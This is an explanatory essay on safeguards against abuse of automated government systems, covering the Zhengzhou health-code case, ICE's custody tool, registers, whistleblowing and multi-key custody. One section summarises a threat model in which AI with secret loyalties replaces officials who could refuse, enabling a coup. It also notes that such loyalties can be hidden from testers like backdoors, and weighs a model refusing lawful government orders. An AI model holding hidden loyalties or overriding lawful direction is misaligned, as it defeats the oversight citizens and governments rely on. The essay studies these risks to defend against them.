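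Data protection authorities are well placed to investigate how data reached the people who misused it. In Zhengzhou, someone must have linked a list of bank customers to the health-code database. An independent authority with the power to inspect the banks and the city's data bureau could have traced that link even if every log of the colour changes had disappeared. The authority would have been much less useful if the law exempted work on "social stability" from its oversight.

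Public registers are easy to read, but their usefulness depends on what organisations enter in them. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that government organisations had published only 5% of their 433 AI systems, or about 22, in the Dutch Algorithm Register. Many of the systems were experimental, and about two-thirds mainly served internal processes, so the low figure partly reflects systems with little effect on the public. But even if all 22 came from the remaining third, the register would have covered only about 15% of that group.

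The auditors also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. Even a register that covered every system wouldn't be enough, because an entry saying that a tool "helps officers make custody decisions" would have been true both before and after ICE removed the release option. Registers should list every recommendation a system can make and the date of the latest change to them.

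Whistleblowers may know about an order to manipulate a system before it takes effect. Three people in Zhengzhou received such an order, and the reports don't mention that any of them objected. All three were punished, although two received only a demerit, so obeying didn't fully protect them. An administrator who receives such an order should ask for it in writing, with its legal basis and the name of the person giving it. The release software can refuse any change without these details and send a copy of them to an outside body. A manager then can't get a change made with just a phone call, and the administrator can give the software's requirements as the reason for the delay.

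Legal protection for employees has to cover what they would report. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act, but an order to lower a threshold in one district may break only national benefits law. An agency should check that its own rules cover reports of such an order before someone has to rely on them.

Shared custody can work in two ways. If the audit office receives copies of the logs or their hashes, the ministry can still change the system but can't secretly alter the logs. Shared keys give stronger protection, because the system accepts a change only if enough custodians sign it.

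Suppose five bodies each hold a signing key and any three signatures are enough. The ministry then can't act alone, but it can still proceed if one key holder is absent or refuses to sign. If the ministry appoints three of the five key holders, however, the arrangement gives no protection against it. Even with independent key holders, the ministry could stop using the system and have staff decide from a spreadsheet. To detect this, the audit office should compare the number of logged decisions with the number of payments or detentions.

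### When software replaces officials who could refuse

Feng and Zhang needed three other people to carry out their order. If each had an independent 30% chance of refusing or warning someone, the chance that at least one would do so was about 66%. It would have been 30% if the order had needed only one person, and zero with software that accepts any command from an authorised account. People with the same boss don't decide independently, so the real chance could be much lower than 66%, but an abuse is still easier when it needs fewer people.

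Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply this reasoning to whole governments in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders who want to seize or keep power illegally need the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and technicians.
2. Some of these people may refuse, and leaders who expect this may not try.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work, so leaders would no longer need their cooperation.
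4. A small group could then take control if the AI systems obeyed its leader, had secret loyalties to it, or were much more capable than anything its opponents could use.

They propose training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and writing these rules into government contracts. Independent experts would check the systems for secret loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from adding them later. Governments would also spread access to powerful systems among several institutions, buy from more than one developer, and tell legislators and other overseers what the systems can do.

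Coups require far more than office work, and governments are unlikely to hand armies and ministries to software quickly, so the full scenario is less likely in the near future. But a benefits agency could use much less capable software to replace the caseworkers who might object to an unlawful suspension. ICE's leaders kept their officers but removed one recommendation, and the number of releases fell by about half.

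The same evidence can also count against the argument, because it suggests that people refuse less often than the theory assumes. In Zhengzhou and at ICE, most subordinates seem to have gone along. If human refusal is already rare, AI removes less protection, but it would still remove some. Around 5% of the people in ICE's cases were released after the change, although the tool never recommended release. Software that carried out the tool's recommendations would have detained most of them.

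The proposed safeguards also have problems. A capable attacker can hide a secret loyalty from testers, just as they can hide a backdoor. A model that follows the law also has to interpret it, and lawyers disagreed for years about ICE's policy. If the model refuses a lawful order, an unelected company has blocked an elected government, but a model that obeys any official who claims legal authority would probably have obeyed Feng too. The system would be safer if it stopped when an order was disputed and sent the question to a named official outside the chain of command, who has to answer for the decision.

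### Leaving elected governments free to change policy

A government that wins an election by promising gentler fraud checks has to be able to raise the threshold for flagging cases. Suppose its predecessor required four of five custodians to approve any change and appointed all five for ten years. Any two of them could then block the change for most of the decade. A supplier could also obstruct such a change through a contract that lets only its own engineers edit the settings, at a price it chooses.

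For this reason, outside bodies should normally be able to see a policy change but not veto it. The ministry would publish the new rule and the reasons for it, and the audit office would check that someone with legal authority had signed it and that the installed settings matched it. The office wouldn't judge whether the policy was wise. A delay of perhaps 14 days before the change took effect would give people time to ask a court to intervene. In an emergency the change could take effect immediately, but it would expire at the end of that period unless the ministry had published it.

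Custodians should have a veto only over changes that would disable the checks, such as switching off the logs or replacing the keys. Parliament should be able to overrule a veto with an open vote. This arrangement makes it harder for a government to adopt a cruel policy in secret, but it can't stop a government from adopting one lawfully.

### Who may direct a language model

In the United States, this dispute now extends to how language models are trained. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04 on the language models that federal agencies buy. It implements the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* and tells agencies to write two principles into their contracts. These are truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", which means models should be nonpartisan and shouldn't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and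 inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Supporters argue that taxpayers shouldn't have to buy a contractor's political opinions. The order's example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and America's Founding Fathers. A ministry has good reason to object if a supplier's hidden preferences affect the ministry's work, since voters can't remove the supplier.

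Critics reply that the government is imposing its own preferences and calling them neutral. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in 2025 that the order would pressure developers to adopt the government's views and undo work on reducing bias, which could make models less accurate. The order also names only one side's ideas as dogma, which makes it hard to call neutral. Developers usually sell one model to many customers, so training it to satisfy a federal agency could also change the answers other customers get.

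On the five questions, M-26-04 does better than the change to ICE's tool because the government published it, with its reasons, before agencies applied it. Its weak point is independent review, because the agency that buys a model also judges whether the model's answers are ideological. A supplier that wants to keep the contract may quietly retrain the model rather than argue. If the new version then summarises a tenant's claim differently, the tenant might never learn why.

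An agency can reduce this problem by putting its policy into standing instructions that it controls, instead of asking the supplier to train the policy into the model. An auditor can read those instructions, and the next government can replace them without buying or training a new model.
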